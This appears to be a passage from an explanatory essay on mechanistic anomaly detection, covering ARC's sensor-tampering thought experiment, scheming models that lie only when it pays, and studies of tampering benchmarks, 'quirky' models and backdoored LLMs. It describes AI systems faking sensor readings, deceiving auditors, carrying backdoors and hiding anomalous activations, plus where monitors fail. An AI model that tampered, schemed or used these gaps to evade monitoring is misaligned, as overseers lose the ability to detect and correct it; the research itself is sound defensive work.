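It is unclear how to use T to build such a monitor. One idea is to match parts of U's computation with parts of T's, and read T's likely answer from the corresponding parts of U. In chess, for example, T could be minimax, which searches every possible continuation to the end of the game, and U could be a neural network that picks a good move quickly. They often choose the same move, but the network need not contain anything that corresponds to the countless positions minimax searches. It is therefore hard to see how matching their parts could explain why they agree, or reveal when the network has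 deliberately played a bad move.

Real systems raise similar problems. T might write a long chain of thought and consult a search engine, while U answers at once. An explanation of why they agree would then have to include facts about what people have published online. Agreement with a panel of experts is even harder to explain, because nobody can inspect the panel's reasoning as a computation. In practice, the monitor may have to learn what is normal from trusted examples, as in the original proposal.

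### New reasons that are harmless

A monitor that learns from examples may treat anything new as suspicious. ARC lists three ways the diamond can appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, someone tries and a clever defence stops them, or someone tampers with the sensors. If the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, a successful defence is as new to the monitor as tampering, so it may flag both.

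Vaniver, a reader of Christiano's essay on the AI Alignment Forum (paulfchristiano, 2022), raised the case of a new cancer drug, which can't cure patients for the usual reason if no earlier drug has cured them. Christiano replied that only the end of the causal chain has to be normal. The patient should look healthy on camera because the patient is healthy, whatever cured them.

The monitor then has to find the right point in the chain, and ARC suggests using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence succeeds, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is still there. A robber who tampers with the sensors has to fake each reading separately. The monitor could look for the point where the causes of the two readings meet, and check that the readings in the new case also come from it.

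Another approach relies on tampering being fragile. If someone carries out only half of an honest plan to protect the diamond, the two sensors will still agree, whether or not the diamond stays, but half of a tampering plan may leave the camera showing a diamond while the plate registers nothing. The owner could ask the model what the sensors would show if parts of a plan were missing, and reject the plan if the sensors disagreed in any of its predictions.

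This test has weaknesses too. A plan with 20 actions has more than a million subsets, so the owner could check only some of them. An AI could also hire one person to tamper with everything, and removing that single action would leave no contradiction. The test can also reject an honest plan. For example, a guard may have to protect both sensors from a robber trying to tamper with them, and the test would reject the guard's plan because carrying out only half of it would leave one sensor exposed.

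False alarms matter less if they only lead to a review. ARC says that for some uses it may be enough to flag unfamiliar situations and supervise them more closely. The company could do this with the first requests in a new language, as long as new kinds of request didn't arrive faster than the panel could review them.

### The usual process when the facts have changed

The monitor can also miss a real failure. In the forum discussion, Ramana Kumar objected that the explanation might still account for the model's predictions when the diamond was no longer safe. For example, a mechanism in the model may behave like a belief in permanent objects on the trusted set but track something else. On a new input, it could predict a normal image even though the diamond was gone.

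Christiano doubted that this could happen and asked for a concrete example. He argued that if the cameras still show a diamond after a theft, something in the world must produce that image, and he expected a model that correctly predicted the image to do so in a detectably different way. He added that it is fine for one explanation to cover both the trusted and the new cases, as long as another covers only the trusted ones, because a new case passes only if every explanation covers it. He was less worried about a model whose predictions were wrong, because developers could retrain it on the new data.

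A shortcut is often an error of this simpler kind. If a probe responds to opening words, the company can retrain it only after the panel has ruled on a request like the one about rye bread, and the monitor gives the company no reason to send the panel one. So Kumar's objection applies fully to a shortcut the probe has used from the start, even if Christiano is right about the diamond.

Christiano is optimistic about telling mechanisms apart partly because of examples in mathematics. One fast test for whether a number n is prime checks whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A number can therefore pass for two different reasons, and a small change to the test can tell them apart. Christiano knew of no case where clearly distinct mechanisms produced the same output and no efficient method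 could distinguish them. He had no proof that such a method always exists, and noted that finding one can be hard.

A scheming model, which behaves well only until it can gain more by behaving badly, raises a related problem. It might give honest answers in training because they serve its long-term goal, and later lie for the same reason. Christiano replied to a similar objection from Vikrant Varma by considering the model's internal decision about whether to be honest. If the model always decides to tell the truth on the trusted set, an explanation that assumes this decision can account for every output there. That explanation fails when the model decides to lie, so the monitor raises an alarm. But if the model had lied in more than a fraction ε of the trusted cases, the explanation would cover too few of them, and the monitor might not flag later lies.

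### Experiments with tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four datasets for studying this problem. One consists of short computer programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault holding a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". All three can be positive after the diamond is gone, for instance if an equally hard rock has replaced it and the program has altered the other two readings.

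The training data included 5,000 trusted programs, on which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40% of the untrusted programs, all the measurements were positive and the diamond was there. In another 10%, all the measurements were positive but the diamond was missing. The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to separate these two groups without using the true answers. They also trained a model on the true answers to see how well a detector could do.

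One of their methods relied on tampering being fragile. When the measurements on an untrusted case contradict one another, some tampering may have partly failed. They trained a probe to distinguish these cases from trusted ones, then used it to score cases where every measurement was positive.

On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to the model trained on true answers. A second dataset contains stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditor. The probe for contradictory measurements did best on these stories but was far from perfect. Some probes trained only on the trusted stories had AUCs well below 0.5, so they tended to rank deception above real success.

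No method made much progress on a dataset about whether a program that passes its tests is correct. This may be because the underlying model learned the task poorly, which limits any monitor that relies on what the model has learned internally. The model's AUC for predicting individual measurements was 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the vault programs.

### Alice, Bob and the monitor's own shortcut

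Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. When the task was addition, for example, Bob's rule accepted a total whose first digit was one too high. They trained 96 of these "quirky" models on 12 sets of questions.

Their monitor learned only from Alice's easy questions. They trained probes on every layer to predict the model's answer, collected the probes' outputs for each question in a list x, and calculated the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the outputs vary together. The monitor scored a new question by its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

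distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The distance measures how unusual a deviation is compared with normal variation. Suppose two layers' outputs vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A deviation of 0.5 is half a standard deviation in the first layer but five in the second, so it adds much more to the distance in the second. The monitor distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUC of 0.94.

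This result could have come from a shortcut. EleutherAI, the research group that ran the study, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by recognising the two names. The group therefore created a larger set of names for each method. The trusted questions used four Alice-like names, and the test questions used 12 other names from each set, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicated the faulty rule.

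The original method did significantly worse on this version. The best monitor trained only on the trusted questions had an average AUC of 0.87. One that also used the unlabelled test questions averaged 0.94, but a company would have to collect a batch of new requests before using that method.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many monitors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. The table gives AUCs for four of the tasks on which both models learned to use the two methods.

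| Task | Mistral, average monitor | Mistral, best monitor | Llama, average monitor | Llama, best monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |

Detection was often excellent in arithmetic, but no monitor worked on every task and model. The columns for the best monitor also overestimate how well a company would do, because it would have to choose its monitor before seeing the results.

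Harmless changes may explain some of the failures. In one set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, and monitors for Mistral had an average AUC of only 0.524. However, the shift was just as extreme in the city questions, and monitors for Mistral did well on those.

Sometimes Bob's faulty rule gives the correct answer, so the output alone doesn't show which method the model used. On these questions, the Mahalanobis monitor for Mistral had an AUC of 0.828, compared with 0.790 when the two methods gave different answers. This is direct evidence that a monitor can detect something unusual behind a correct answer. It is less clear whether the monitor detected the faulty rule, because the model has to identify which set a name belongs to before choosing a method, and the monitor may be responding to that.

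Running several monitors together might not help much. Johnston and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis monitor's scores correlated at 0.97 and 0.99 with those of two other monitors that used activations, so they tended to fail on the same tasks. Its scores correlated at only 0.60 with those of a monitor that estimated how internal changes would affect the network's answer, but simply combining the two kinds of information didn't improve detection.

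### Testing whether two cases depend on the same weights

A more recent method avoids comparing activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects its loss on trusted cases and on the new case. If two cases depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The basic score is the average correlation with the n trusted cases:

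score(x) = (1/n) × Σ corr[loss on trusted case i, loss on x]

The loss on x measures how far the altered model's answer differs from the original model's, so the method doesn't need the correct answer. A low score suggests an unusual mechanism.

The researchers tested this on language models with backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger. In one model, the trigger was a user biography that described a software engineer. On that model, the method had an AUC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.761 for the best of the other methods. On a model trained to make its unusual activations look normal, the method had an AUC of 1.000, compared with 0.910 for the best alternative.

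These results are much more consistent than those for quirky models, but a backdoor is a favourable case because it adds a separate mechanism that plays no part in the trusted cases. By contrast, the company's proxy may have used the telltale opening to get the right answer throughout the trusted set. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs trusted mechanisms as well as trusted outputs, and that these may be hard to obtain. Detection worsened only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted cases contained the backdoor's trigger, but all 300 harmful requests in the company's original sample contain the telltale opening.

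The method also takes much more computation than checking activations, so the researchers suggest using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that uses less. One way they propose to set the threshold is to allow false alarms on, say, 5% of trusted cases. With a million requests a day, that would mean about 50,000 false alarms, even if the new requests were no more varied than the trusted ones. Limiting false alarms to 100 a day would require a rate of 0.01%, at which the monitor might miss many anomalies despite its high AUC.
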